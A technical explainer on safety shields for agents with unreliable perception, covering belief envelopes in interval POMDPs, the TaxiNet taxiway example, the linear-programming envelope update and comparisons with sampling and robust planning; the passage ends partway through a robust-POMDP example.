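# Safety guarantees for agents with unreliable perception: belief envelopes in partially observable Markov decision processes

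## Acting on a hidden state through a sensor that makes mistakes

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a world whose true state it cannot see. The agent relies on observations, some of which are wrong. Examples include a robot that finds its position with a camera and a neural network, and an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The agent can use its observations to calculate a probability for each state it might be in, and its designers can base safety rules on those probabilities. For example, a rule might allow the agent to turn left only if a left turn is very probably harmless. The reliability of these rules depends on the error rates that the designers assume for the sensor, which are uncertain because they come from a limited number of test images. A belief envelope is a way to keep the safety rules valid despite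 this uncertainty.

### The model and the Bayes update

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) defines a POMDP as a tuple (S, A, O, T, Z), where S, A and O are finite sets of states, actions and observations. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The perception model Z(o|s) gives the probability that the perception system reports o when the true state is s. Many versions of the model also include a reward for each action, which helps in choosing good actions but isn't used to estimate the current state.

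A belief b is a probability distribution over the states, given the actions and observations so far. After each action a and observation o the agent replaces b with a new belief b′. It first predicts, moving the old probabilities forward through the transition probabilities:

y(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

It then weights each predicted state by the probability that this state would have produced the observation:

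u(s′) = Z(o|s′) · y(s′)

The weighted numbers no longer add up to 1, so the agent normalises them, dividing each by their total:

b′(s′) = u(s′) / Σⱼ u(j)

This is Bayes' rule with no approximation, so b′ is the correct conditional probability if T, Z and the starting belief are correct. Any error must come from those inputs. Scarbro and Mangal take T as exact and treat only Z as uncertain, which is reasonable for a machine whose movements engineers understand much better than its neural network's mistakes.

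### An aircraft on a taxiway

A recurring test problem in this line of work is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From a camera picture, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, turned the problem into a small grid of 15 states. Distance, up to 8 metres on either side, falls into five bands (the centre, two on the left and two on the right). Heading, up to 35 degrees either way, falls into three (straight, left and right). Scarbro and Mangal use a single failure state, with no way out of it, for a plane that leaves the taxiway or turns too far, which brings the total to 16.

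The plane has three actions (go straight, steer left, steer right) and rolls forward whichever it takes. In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, each action has one fixed result. A plane on the centreline that points straight and steers left ends up one band to the left, pointing left. If it then goes straight, it moves another band to the left. If it steers right, it straightens out and stays in its band. If it steers left again, it exceeds the permitted angle and fails. A plane that already points left in the outermost left band also fails if it goes straight. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, added a small chance that a plane told to go straight veers left or right because of wind or a steering fault.

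### Why a table can stand in for a camera and a neural network

The same position on the taxiway can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and the state of the camera. No one has a practical formula for those images, and the network that reads them may have millions of parameters. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore treat the camera and network as a single component that takes in the true state and outputs a reported state. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known true states, sorted its numerical outputs into the bands of the grid, and counted how often each true state led to each report. Dividing each count by the number of images for that true state gives an entry of Z. Their results for heading were as follows.

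| True heading | Test images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In each row of this table, every entry except the correct report is perception error. The network got about 70% of all headings right, but it almost always recognised a plane pointing left and recognised one pointing right only about half the time. The Bayes update needs the separate rows because accuracy differs this much between headings.

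Each row gives the probability of each report in a given state. The agent needs the probability of each state given a report, which can be very different. Suppose that all three headings are equally likely beforehand and TaxiNet reports "straight". The probability of that report is 0.675 if the plane is pointing straight, 0.043 if left and 0.377 if right. Normalising these values gives a belief of about 0.62 for straight, 0.04 for left and 0.34 for right.

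Replacing pictures with a table requires assumptions that may not hold. In a POMDP the report depends only on the current state, so two pictures taken a second apart from the same spot count as independent draws, though a low sun would presumably spoil both. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the mix of images stays fixed over time and that their test images are a fair sample of it. Changes in lighting alone make this less plausible, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) splits the Boeing images into bright and dark sets, each with its own error table. However, a table with one row per state can still be used when the controller changes. A new controller may bring the plane to the edge of the taxiway more often, but as Scarbro and Mangal point out, this changes how often each row is used and not the values in it.

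### What a wrong error rate does

In the smallest useful case, an agent is equally likely to start in position A or B. The designers estimate that its sensor reports the correct position 90% of the time in either position. The agent stays put and the sensor reports A. The weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B, and dividing by their sum gives a belief of 0.9 in A. This calculation gives a single belief because it treats the estimated error rates as exact. If an action is safe only in A and the safety rule requires a probability of at least 0.85 that the action is safe, the agent may take it.

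If the sensor is actually right only 70% of the time, the weights should have been 0.35 and 0.15, the belief should have been 0.7, and the rule should have blocked the action. Over many such occasions, the action would be unsafe three times in ten, rather than the one in ten the agent calculated. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the error is in the sensor accuracy the agent assumed.

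After a second report of A, the single belief rises to 0.988, while the correct belief is 0.845, just short of the required 0.85. The correct belief passes 0.85 only after a third report of A, when it reaches 0.927. An agent with the wrong table therefore acts two readings too early.

### Shields and the three ways a run can end

Such a rule is a simple shield, a filter that checks each action the agent proposes at run time and blocks those that do not meet a safety condition. The agent can be of any kind, including a neural network that learned by trial and error and has no safety guarantee of its own.

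A shield is easiest to build for an agent that always knows its true state. Such a perfect-perception shield, Ω(s), lists the allowed actions for each state s. Scarbro and Mangal accept any such list, however it was made. Their main method starts from a set of safe states and allows an action if the next state is likely enough to be in that set. On the taxiway, a plane that points right may not steer right, and a plane that points left in the outermost left band may only steer right.

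An agent with an unreliable sensor cannot look up Ω(s), since it does not know s. It can, however, add up its belief over all the states in which Ω allows the action a:

φₐ(b) = the sum of b(s) over every state s with a in Ω(s)

The result is the probability, under belief b, that the action is on the list. The shield blocks the action if this probability is below a threshold β. Suppose TaxiNet has just reported "straight" and the plane is certainly on the centreline. The probability is 1 for going straight, which cannot cause a failure there in a single step, whatever the heading. It is 0.96 for steering left, which is forbidden only if the plane points left, and 0.66 for steering right, which is forbidden if the plane points right. With β at 0.85, the shield blocks the right turn and allows the other two actions. The threshold applies to one action at one moment. The probability of completing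 a whole run without failing is a different quantity, and is generally lower when every step carries some risk.

Earlier shields for POMDPs did not use probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the shield tracks only the belief support, the set of states to which a belief gives more than zero probability. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid the bad states with certainty from every support that could follow. The shield needs no error rates, so mistakes in estimating them cannot invalidate its guarantee, provided the designers have not overlooked a possible transition or observation. However, it treats rare errors the same as common ones. In the example with two positions, B stays in the support however many times the sensor reports A, so an action that is disastrous in B stays blocked forever.

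A shielded run ends in one of three ways. It fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state. It is stuck if the shield blocks every action. It is safe if neither happens within the step limit, which is 20 steps for the taxiing problem in Scarbro and Mangal's experiments.

Stuck runs are easy to produce even when Ω allows some action in every state. For example, the plane might be in the outermost left band and equally likely to point left or right. Ω allows only steering right if the plane points left, and forbids only steering right if it points right. Every action then has a score of 0.5, so any higher threshold leaves the agent with no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues mention some responses (taking another picture, halting, alerting a human operator) but don't model them.

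A perfect-perception shield can also, on its own, permit no action in some states. Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state, so at least one action always passed, even if it was very unsafe. Scarbro and colleagues hold all actions to the same fixed standard. This gives a safety guarantee over a whole run for an agent with perfect perception, provided the agent never reaches a state where no action meets the standard.

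### The belief envelope and its older names

If the designers do not know Z exactly, they can give a lower and an upper bound for each entry. The model is then an interval POMDP, and each table within the bounds can produce a different belief from the same history. A belief envelope is a set that contains every belief compatible with the history and the bounds. It may also contain other beliefs, because a larger set with a simple shape is far easier to compute and update than the exact set.

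The shield then allows an action only if its score reaches β under every belief in the envelope. With a sensor that is right between 70% and 90% of the time, one report of A leaves beliefs in A from 0.7 to 0.9. The lowest is below 0.85, so the shield blocks the action that was allowed under the single belief. It blocks the action again after the second report and allows it after the third. If the sensor really was right 90% of the time, the first two refusals were unnecessary, and the agent lost two steps because the shield guarded against a greater danger than the agent faced.

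The term "belief envelope" seems to have entered the POMDP literature with Scarbro and Mangal's paper in April 2026, but the idea is much older. Statisticians and philosophers use the term "credal set" for a set of probability distributions, usually convex, that represents doubt about which distribution is right. Scarbro and Mangal use that name in an appendix, and others say "set of beliefs". The word "envelope" was already used in the theory of evidence for the bounds of a set of distributions. *Approximate Deduction in Single Evidential Bodies* (Ruspini, 1986, put online in 2013) defines a probability envelope as bounds that cannot be tightened without excluding some member of the set. A belief envelope does not have to be this tight.

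Fagin and Halpern come closer to the present use in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013, dating from 1990). They update a set of distributions by conditioning each member on the new evidence and taking the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. They also noted that keeping only these bounds between updates loses information, though a pair of bounds may be easier to handle than a whole set. Computing a belief envelope involves the same trade-off at every step. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) calls their rule credal conditioning and describes it as more conservative than Dempster's rule, the older method that Fagin and Halpern had criticised.

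The vocabulary is less settled in POMDP research. *RAPID* (2012), a planning method, uses "envelope" differently, to mean a limited set of states on which the planner concentrates. *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015) uses the idea but not the name. It allows the probability of a wrong observation to differ from its nominal value and derives a corresponding "robust belief update". *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) shows that planning for several rival models at once can be recast as planning from a set of initial beliefs. The latter two look for a policy that does well in the worst case, whereas Scarbro and Mangal keep the policy unchanged and use the set of beliefs to decide which of its actions to allow.

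## How a belief envelope is computed, step by step

An envelope update has to cover every belief that could result from predicting, weighting and normalising any belief in the old envelope under any perception model within the interval bounds. There are infinitely many combinations of belief and model, so a program cannot check them one at a time. Scarbro and Mangal instead compute the limits of the new envelope with linear programmes. A linear programme is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities, in which no unknown multiplies or divides another. Standard software solves such problems quickly, and the resulting limits hold for every permitted combination of values.

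The Bayes update is nonlinear when both the belief and the error rates are unknown, because it multiplies one by the other and then divides by a total that depends on both. Most of the method consists of rewriting these two operations.

This section illustrates each step with a small example that Scarbro and Mangal use to check their method. The example has two states and an action that leaves the state unchanged. The old envelope gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor can report o or ō, and it has just reported o.

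### The old envelope and the prediction

The old envelope is the set of all beliefs b that satisfy

A b ≤ d,  b ≥ 0,  Σₛ b(s) = 1

The rows of the matrix A form the template. Each row is a direction, and the matching entry of d is how far the envelope extends in that direction. With a box template, which Scarbro and Mangal use throughout, each row corresponds to a single state, so d holds an upper and a lower bound on the probability of each state. In the example, the rows give b₁ ≤ 0.6 and b₁ ≥ 0.4, and b₂ is 1 − b₁. If the designers know the starting belief exactly, the first envelope contains only that belief.

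The prediction is the same sum as before, now in matrix form:

y = Tᵀb

Here T is the table of transition probabilities for the chosen action, and the raised T means its rows and columns are swapped. The probabilities are known, so the equation is already linear and goes into the linear programme unchanged. In the example nothing moves, so y equals b.

### Weighting by an error rate that is only known within limits

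When the report o arrives, the update multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of that report:

u(s) = y(s) · w(s)

The symbol w(s) stands for Z(o|s), which may now take any value in its interval. The method first trims this interval. The probabilities of all reports in a state must add up to 1, so bounds on the other reports also limit this one. In the example, the interval for o in state 1 runs from 0.65 to 0.95. The other report, ō, has a probability between 0.10 and 0.30 in that state, so the probability of o must lie between 0.70 and 0.90. In state 2, the same reasoning narrows the interval from 0.10–0.50 to 0.20–0.40.

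The product of y(s) and w(s) is the first obstacle, because both are unknown. Scarbro and Mangal replace it with a standard relaxation that G. P. McCormick published in 1976. Suppose that y lies between L and U, and w between w⁻ and w⁺. Then y − L and w − w⁻ are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0 gives

y·w ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻

The right-hand side is linear, since L and w⁻ are fixed numbers. Repeating the argument with the other limits gives three more inequalities. The method then drops the requirement that u equals y·w and asks only that u satisfy all four:

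- u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻
- u ≥ w⁺y + Uw − Uw⁺
- u ≤ w⁻y + Uw − Uw⁻
- u ≤ w⁺y + Lw − Lw⁺

For state 1 in the example, suppose y = 0.5 and w = 0.8. The true product is 0.40, and the four inequalities allow any value from 0.39 to 0.41. They always allow the true product, along with some false values. The false values can only enlarge the envelope, so it still contains every belief it should. The limits L and U are the smallest and largest values of y(s) over the old envelope, and finding them requires solving two more small optimisation problems for each state.

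### Removing the division

The new belief is b′(s) = u(s) / Σⱼ u(j), and the total in the denominator changes with the unknowns. To find how far the new envelope extends in a direction c, the method has to maximise a ratio:

Σₛ c(s)u(s) / Σₛ u(s)

A change of variables that Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1962 turns this into a linear programme. Multiplying all the weights u by the same number does not change the ratio, so the method multiplies every unknown by a common factor t and requires the scaled weights to add up to 1. The scaled weights are then the new belief, and the ratio becomes an ordinary weighted sum. Each constraint keeps its form, with its constant multiplied by t. For example, y₁ ≤ 0.6 becomes ỹ₁ ≤ 0.6t, where ỹ₁ is the scaled version of y₁. The factor t is one more unknown, but it is multiplied only by fixed numbers, so the problem is linear. Unlike McCormick's inequalities,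 this step involves no approximation, and the scaled problem has the same best value as the original.

### One linear programme for each direction

Solving the problem once for each row of the template gives the new vector d, and so the new envelope. The example needs two linear programmes, one for the lowest value of b₁′ and one for the highest. The table shows where these two extremes occur. Its middle row, which is not in the paper, shows the single belief that results from taking the midpoint of every interval.

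| | b₁ | w₁ | w₂ | u₁ | u₂ | b₁′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 7/13 ≈ 0.538 |
| Midpoints | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 8/11 ≈ 0.727 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 27/31 ≈ 0.871 |

In the lowest case the weights add up to 0.52, so the scaling factor t is 1/0.52, or 25/13. The new envelope is the set of beliefs with b₁′ between 7/13 and 27/31. The report of o has moved the whole envelope towards state 1 but also widened it from 0.20 to about 0.33, because the uncertainty about the sensor adds to the uncertainty about the state.

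The taxiway model has 16 states, so a box template has 32 directions. After every observation, the shield solves 32 linear programmes, each with 65 unknowns (b, y, w and u for each state, plus t). It solves further programmes to find L and U. Each new bound is the extreme value over a set that includes every permitted combination of old belief and error rates, so if the old envelope contained every reachable belief, the new one does too. A box usually also contains some unreachable beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal mention other shapes, such as zonotopes and ellipsoids, that could fit more tightly but would need more computation.

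### Testing an action

Once the shield has the envelope, it tests each action with one more linear programme. The score φₐ(b), the probability under b that Ω allows action a, is a plain sum of entries of b, and the beliefs in the envelope already add up to 1, so no rescaling is necessary. The shield finds

p(a) = the smallest value of φₐ(b) over all b in the envelope

and allows the action if p(a) is at least β.

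Suppose an action is safe only in state 1 of the example. Its score is then b₁′, whose lowest value is 7/13 (about 0.538), so the shield blocks the action at β = 0.6. It would allow the action for any β up to 7/13. A shield that used only the belief in the middle row of the table would compute a score of 0.727 and allow the action at β = 0.6.

For a box template, this test does not strictly need a solver because the minimum has a simple formula. The minimum occurs at a belief that puts as much probability as the bounds permit on the states where Ω forbids the action. The lowest score is therefore the larger of two numbers: the sum of the lower bounds over the allowed states, and 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds over the forbidden states. Suppose an envelope over three states gives the first a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and each of the others a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. An action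 that Ω forbids only in the third state then has a lowest score of max(0.5 + 0.1, 1 − 0.3) = 0.7, so it fails at β = 0.85. It would pass only if the upper bound on the third state fell to 0.15.

### Can a single update make the set nonconvex?

A set of beliefs is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. An envelope defined by linear inequalities is always convex. Scarbro and Mangal write that the exact set of reachable beliefs can become nonconvex after one update, even when the current set is convex, because of the product y·w and the division that follows. They give this as one reason for approximating the exact set.

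For the update that their shield performs, this is not so. The calculation is short, though it does not appear in their paper. Each w(s) varies in its own interval, whatever the error rates are in the other states. For a given y, the condition that u(s) = y(s)·w(s) for some permitted w(s) is therefore the same as

w⁻(s) · y(s) ≤ u(s) ≤ w⁺(s) · y(s)

If u(s) lies between these limits and y(s) is positive, the ratio u(s)/y(s) is a permitted error rate that produces u(s). If y(s) is zero, u(s) must also be zero, and any permitted rate works. Since w⁻ and w⁺ are fixed numbers, the inequalities are linear in y and u. The old envelope is convex and the prediction is linear, so the possible lists of weights u form a convex set.

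The set stays convex when each list of weights in it is normalised, meaning divided by its total. If u and v are two lists in the set, any belief on the line between their normalised versions is a sum of u and v with positive coefficients. Dividing both coefficients by their sum gives a list on the line between u and v, which is in the original set because that set is convex. Normalising this list gives back the belief, because rescaling a list does not change its normalised version, so the belief is in the new set.

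It also follows that McCormick's inequalities do not loosen the bounds here. At y = 0.5 in the example, they allowed a weight of 0.41 with a rate of 0.8, whose true product is 0.40, but a rate of 0.82 is also permitted and gives exactly 0.41. If w may take any value in its interval, the four inequalities allow weights from 0.35 to 0.45, which are also the limits of the true product. In general, the tightest bounds on u that they permit are w⁻y and w⁺y. Replacing all four with w⁻y ≤ u ≤ w⁺y would therefore give the same envelope, and the linear programmes would no longer need w, L or U. Scarbro and Mangal do not report running times for this shorter form.

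For this claim, Scarbro and Mangal cite a 2008 paper by Noack, Klumpp and colleagues, which studies the same kind of update for continuous states. *Nonlinear Bayesian Estimation with Convex Sets of Probability Densities* shows that combining a convex set of prior distributions with a convex set of likelihoods usually gives a nonconvex result. A likelihood here is the whole list of values w(s) for the report that arrived. But the paper's sets of likelihoods can have any convex shape, so the value in one state may depend on the value in another, which separate intervals rule out. The paper also proves that the result is convex if either set has only one member. This conflicts with an appendix in which Scarbro and Mangal say that normalisation can destroy convexity even when the update starts from a single belief.

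### Where nonconvexity does arise

The set of possible new beliefs can be nonconvex if the error rates are tied across states. Consider three states, A, B and C. Before the report arrives, their probabilities are α/2, (1 − α)/2 and 1/2, where α is unknown. The report has probability β̂ in A, 1 − β̂ in B and 1/2 in C, where β̂ is also unknown, so a higher rate in A always means a lower one in B. If α and β̂ are both 1, the new belief is (2/3, 0, 1/3). If both are 0, it is (0, 2/3, 1/3). The belief halfway between these gives each state probability 1/3, which requires α·β̂ and (1 − α)(1 − β̂) to both equal 1/2. The two products are equal only if α + β̂ = 1, and then neither exceeds 1/4, so no choice of α and β̂ produces the halfway belief. If the rates in A and B could vary separately between 0 and 1, setting both to 1 and α to 1/2 would produce it.

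Such ties are plausible in practice, since fog on a camera lens would presumably raise the error rates in many positions at once. Scarbro and Mangal's method can include these constraints as long as they are linear, but the argument that McCormick's inequalities are exact no longer applies.

The other source of nonconvexity is an unknown perception model that stays fixed throughout a run. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely and the sensor reports o twice. Between the two reports, an agent in A moves to B with probability 1/2, and agents in B or C stay put. The probability of o is 1/2 in B and in C, and an unknown r in A. After the first report, the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio r : 1/2 : 1/2, and the possible beliefs form a straight line. After the second, the ratio is 2r² : 1 + r : 1. An agent that stayed in A contributes a factor of r for each report, while one that moved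 to B contributes r only for the first. The possible beliefs therefore form a curve, and the straight line between any two points on it lies outside the set, apart from its endpoints.

This second case is consistent with the claim about one update. In their formal definition of the exact set, Scarbro and Mangal hold a single unknown perception model fixed for the whole history, and under that definition a convex set can become nonconvex at the next observation. Their envelope update uses a weaker assumption, which lets the error rates take new values within the bounds at every step. They chose it so that the guarantee covers error rates that change during a run, and so that the shield needs to store only the current envelope, not the full history. Because the error rates at each step don't depend on earlier ones, the convexity calculation applies to every update.

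Noack and colleagues showed that a connected set of distributions, even a nonconvex one, gives the same lowest and highest probability for any event as its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The action test uses one such event, "the action is on the list of Ω", so a shield that used the hull would make the same decisions as one that used the exact set.

### The growing number of corners

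Exact propagation takes a lot of computation because the set can have so many corners, or vertices. The corners of a convex set with flat sides describe it fully, and the lowest score of any action always occurs at one of them, so an exact method could store the corners and update each one. Every corner of the new set comes from a corner of the old set combined with a choice, for each state, between the lowest and the highest error rate. With n states there are 2ⁿ such choices. Starting from a single belief spread over n states, one observation can produce 2ⁿ − 2 corners (choosing all the lowest rates or all the highest gives a belief inside the set). That is two corners for two states, the endpoints of an interval, but as many as 32,766 for the 15 positions on the taxiway, and each of those can branch again at the next observation. The box template needs 32 numbers, however long the run.

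Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) faced the same difficulty in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, which considers a system that estimates the current level of danger from a sequence of noisy readings. In their main example, a plane is about to land while a maintenance vehicle near the runway may cross. The plane's perception module reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but the transitions are uncertain because nobody can attach a probability to what the driver will do. Scarbro and Mangal study the reverse case, with known transitions and uncertain observation probabilities.

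Uncertain transitions also turn one belief into a set of beliefs, and the update again keeps a convex set convex, for much the same reason as with intervals. In each state, we can replace the product of the unknown belief and the unknown choice of action with the share of probability that follows each action, and the limits on those shares are linear. Junges and colleagues therefore track only the corners of the set. After each observation, they update the corners and use a solver to discard any that now lie inside the convex hull of the others.

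This convex-hull filtering is exact, but it cannot always keep the list of corners short. Junges and colleagues constructed a family of models with 2n + 1 states in which the set has 2ⁿ corners after any sequence of more than two observations. Each model has n pairs of states, and each pair holds a probability of 1/n. An unknown choice puts all of that probability in either the "high" or the "low" state of the pair, so every combination of choices is a separate corner. The monitor also cannot safely discard corners that currently seem harmless. In a variant of these models, every corner becomes the most dangerous one under some continuation of the readings, and a monitor that had dropped it would underestimate the risk.

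Rounding small probabilities down to zero is no safer. In one example, the monitor removes a state whose probability is 1/4. The next reading can only come from a successor of that state, so the monitor assigns probability zero to a reading it has just received.

How often the corners multiply in practice depends on the problem. Junges and colleagues ran their monitors on 50 random sequences of readings per problem, with a limit of one second per update. For a version of the airport problem with 20,910 states, convex-hull filtering handled all 50 sequences up to 500 readings and stored at most seven beliefs at the hundredth reading. Without the step that discards interior beliefs, no sequence reached 100 readings. But when they gave the sensor an internal state, in a model of about the same size, convex-hull filtering also failed on all 50. In a pursuit problem with just 2,161 states, it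 finished only one sequence. The total number of states matters less than how many of them remain possible after a given sequence of readings and how many choices lead to them.

The alternative to tracking beliefs by filtering is to copy the model for each moment in the history and send every path that disagrees with the readings back to the start. Linear programming can then find the highest probability of ending in a dangerous state. The computation takes polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the history. This method completed all 50 sequences of 500 readings in the modified airport problem with 20,232 states, where filtering had completed none.

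The convexity calculation suggests a similar route for interval POMDPs, which Scarbro and Mangal do not try. Normalising only rescales the weights, so it can wait until the end of the history. The weights after step k then depend on those after step k − 1 through linear inequalities alone:

w⁻ · (Tᵀuₖ₋₁) ≤ uₖ ≤ w⁺ · (Tᵀuₖ₋₁)

Here w⁻ and w⁺ are the limits for the report received at step k, and the multiplication is done state by state. Stacking these inequalities for the whole history and applying the Charnes–Cooper change of variables once gives the exact worst score of an action without a template. The linear programme has n unknowns per step, or about 320 for a 20-step run on the taxiway. Scarbro and Mangal reject recomputing from the full history because it scales much worse than carrying an envelope forward. Their choice is clearly right for an agent that runs for hours but less obviously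 right for runs of 20 or 30 steps, and they give no timings that would settle the question.

### Sampling beliefs instead of bounding them

Scarbro and Mangal also offer forward sampling, a method that needs less computation and uses no linear programmes. The shield stores up to 500 beliefs. At each step it draws 100 random vectors of observation probabilities within the interval bounds and uses them to update the stored beliefs with Bayes' rule. It then evaluates an action by its lowest score among the stored beliefs.

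Each stored belief comes from permitted error rates, so the agent might correctly hold it. But the sample covers only part of the reachable set, whereas the envelope covers all of it and more. The lowest score in a sample is never below the true minimum, and it is above it whenever the sample misses the worst belief. An action then looks safer than it is, and the shield may allow it when it should block it. The sampling method therefore has no soundness proof, whereas an envelope's errors only make actions look more dangerous than they are.

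Random draws are also a poor way to find the worst belief. Starting from a known belief, the worst case for an action occurs when the received report has its lowest probability in every state where Ω allows the action and its highest in every state where Ω forbids it. In the two-state example, this is the corner at w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4. If a sampler draws each rate uniformly and independently from its interval, one draw in four lands in the worse half of both intervals. With 15 states, only one draw in 32,768 lands in the worse half of every interval, and 100 draws have about a 0.3% chance of including one. States with very little probability barely affect the score, so the practical error may be much smaller than these odds suggest, but Scarbro and Mangal give no bound on it. They still use forward sampling on all four test problems, including the two largest, with 82 and 344 states, where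 updating the envelope by linear programming is impractical.

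## Why an envelope is wider than a single belief

If the estimated error rates lie within the interval bounds, the envelope contains the single belief, so an action's lowest score over the envelope is at most its score under the single belief. After any given history, an envelope shield therefore blocks every action that a single-belief shield would block, and often blocks others too.

How many more it blocks depends on the envelope's width. Some of that width comes from what the designers don't know about the sensor, and some from assuming that the sensor may change during a run. The box template can add more. Each source has a different remedy, so the examples below separate them.

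### One unknown sensor

The two-state sensor from the earlier example reports o with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The action still leaves the state unchanged, but the starting belief is now 0.5 in each state, so any width in the envelope must come from the sensor. After one report of o, the midpoint rates of 0.8 and 0.3 give a single belief in which state 1 has probability 0.8/1.1, or 0.73. In the envelope, that probability ranges from 0.7/1.1 to 0.9/1.1, or from 0.64 to 0.82.

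Suppose the next report is ō. With the midpoint rates, the weight of state 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the weight of state 2 is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the single belief in state 1 falls to 0.16/0.37, or about 0.43.

If the rates are unknown but constant, the weights are w₁(1 − w₁) and w₂(1 − w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of o in the two states. The first weight lies between 0.09 (at w₁ = 0.9) and 0.21 (at w₁ = 0.7), and the second between 0.16 (at w₂ = 0.2) and 0.24 (at w₂ = 0.4). The belief in state 1 therefore ranges from 0.09/(0.09 + 0.24) = 0.27 to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.16) = 0.57. Tighter bounds could narrow this range, but a better algorithm could not, because each value in it is the correct belief for some sensor that the current bounds permit.

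### A sensor that may change between readings

The envelope update lets the error rates take new values at every step. The lowest belief in state 1 comes from using w₁ = 0.7 for the first report and w₁ = 0.9 for the second, which gives state 1 a weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. State 2 gets at most 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the lowest belief is 0.07/0.39 = 0.18. The opposite choices give the highest belief, 0.27/0.39 = 0.69. The range is 0.51 wide, compared with 0.29 for a sensor with constant error rates.

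To reach the lower end, the sensor must be at its least likely to report o when o arrives and at its most likely when ō arrives. A sensor whose rates drifted for unrelated reasons would rarely do this many times in a row, but the bounds permit it and the envelope has to include it. The difference grows with the number of readings:

| Assumption about the sensor | After o | After o, then ō | After eight o and two ō |
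|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint rates, treated as exact | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.995 |
| Unknown rates that stay constant | 0.64 to 0.82 | 0.27 to 0.57 | 0.95 to almost 1 |
| Unknown rates that may change | 0.64 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.69 | 0.58 to almost 1 |

Ten readings, eight of them o, are strong evidence for state 1 if the sensor's rates are constant, whatever their exact values. An action that is safe only in state 1 would then have a lowest score of 0.95 and pass a threshold of 0.85. If the rates may change, the action's lowest score is 0.58 and the shield blocks it. In the worst case, each o favours state 1 by only 7 to 4, while each ō favours state 2 by 8 to 1, so one ō cancels nearly four o readings.

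More readings may not narrow the envelope. If the agent can't assume a constant sensor, its lowest belief in state 1 rises in the long run only if more than about 79% of the reports are o. Suppose the agent is in state 1 and its sensor reports o 75% of the time, well within the bounds. After 100 readings, 75 of them o, the lowest belief in state 1 is below 0.0001, and the envelope covers almost everything from 0 to 1. With a sensor it could assume was constant, the agent's lowest belief would be practically 1 after the same readings. An agent that keeps moving is usually less affected, because random movement weakens the link between old readings and the current state.

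Scarbro and Mangal accept this extra width in order to cover a changing sensor without storing the history. In their tests, however, they kept the sensor constant within each run. Their interval-based shields already guard against an adversary that changes the rates at every step, so testing with one would have made the shields look better than they do against a constant sensor.

Whether the wider assumption suits a particular machine depends on where the bounds came from. Scarbro and Mangal derive theirs from a limited number of labelled images, so the intervals mainly describe uncertainty about one constant table of error rates, and they acknowledge that a fixed model may be more appropriate in that case. Cloud or dusk could change the error rates during a run, and the wider assumption covers such changes only if the new rates stay within the intervals. The calculation doesn't ensure that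 they will, because the intervals were sized for sampling error.

### The same choice in robust planning

Researchers who study planning with uncertain probabilities faced this choice earlier. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models in which the agent can see its state but knows the transition probabilities only within limits. Researchers usually define the worst case as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the unknown probabilities to harm the agent most.

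How much harm nature can do depends on whether it can set the probabilities in different states independently, a property called rectangularity, and whether it must keep to its choices. Separate intervals for each state are rectangular, but a rule that a probability in one state must be twice a probability in another is not. Uncertainty is static if nature chooses once for the whole run, and dynamic if it may choose again each time.

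For an agent that can see its state, the second rule often makes no difference. If the uncertainty is rectangular for every pair of state and action, a policy that depends only on the current state does as well as one that uses memory. Nature then cannot do more harm by changing its choice, which was already the most harmful. When the state is hidden, the agent generally needs memory, so this argument fails. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two assumptions can lead to different optimal rewards in robust POMDPs.

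The proof uses a small example with two unknown probabilities, p and q. A run enters one of two branches with equal probability, and the agent can tell which branch it is in. It then chooses action a or b without seeing the state that determines its reward. In the second branch, b earns 200 with probability q, and a earns 100 with probability 1 − q. In the first branch, the same rule applies in one case out of ten. In the other nine, a earns 200 with probability p, and b earns 100 with probability 1 − p.

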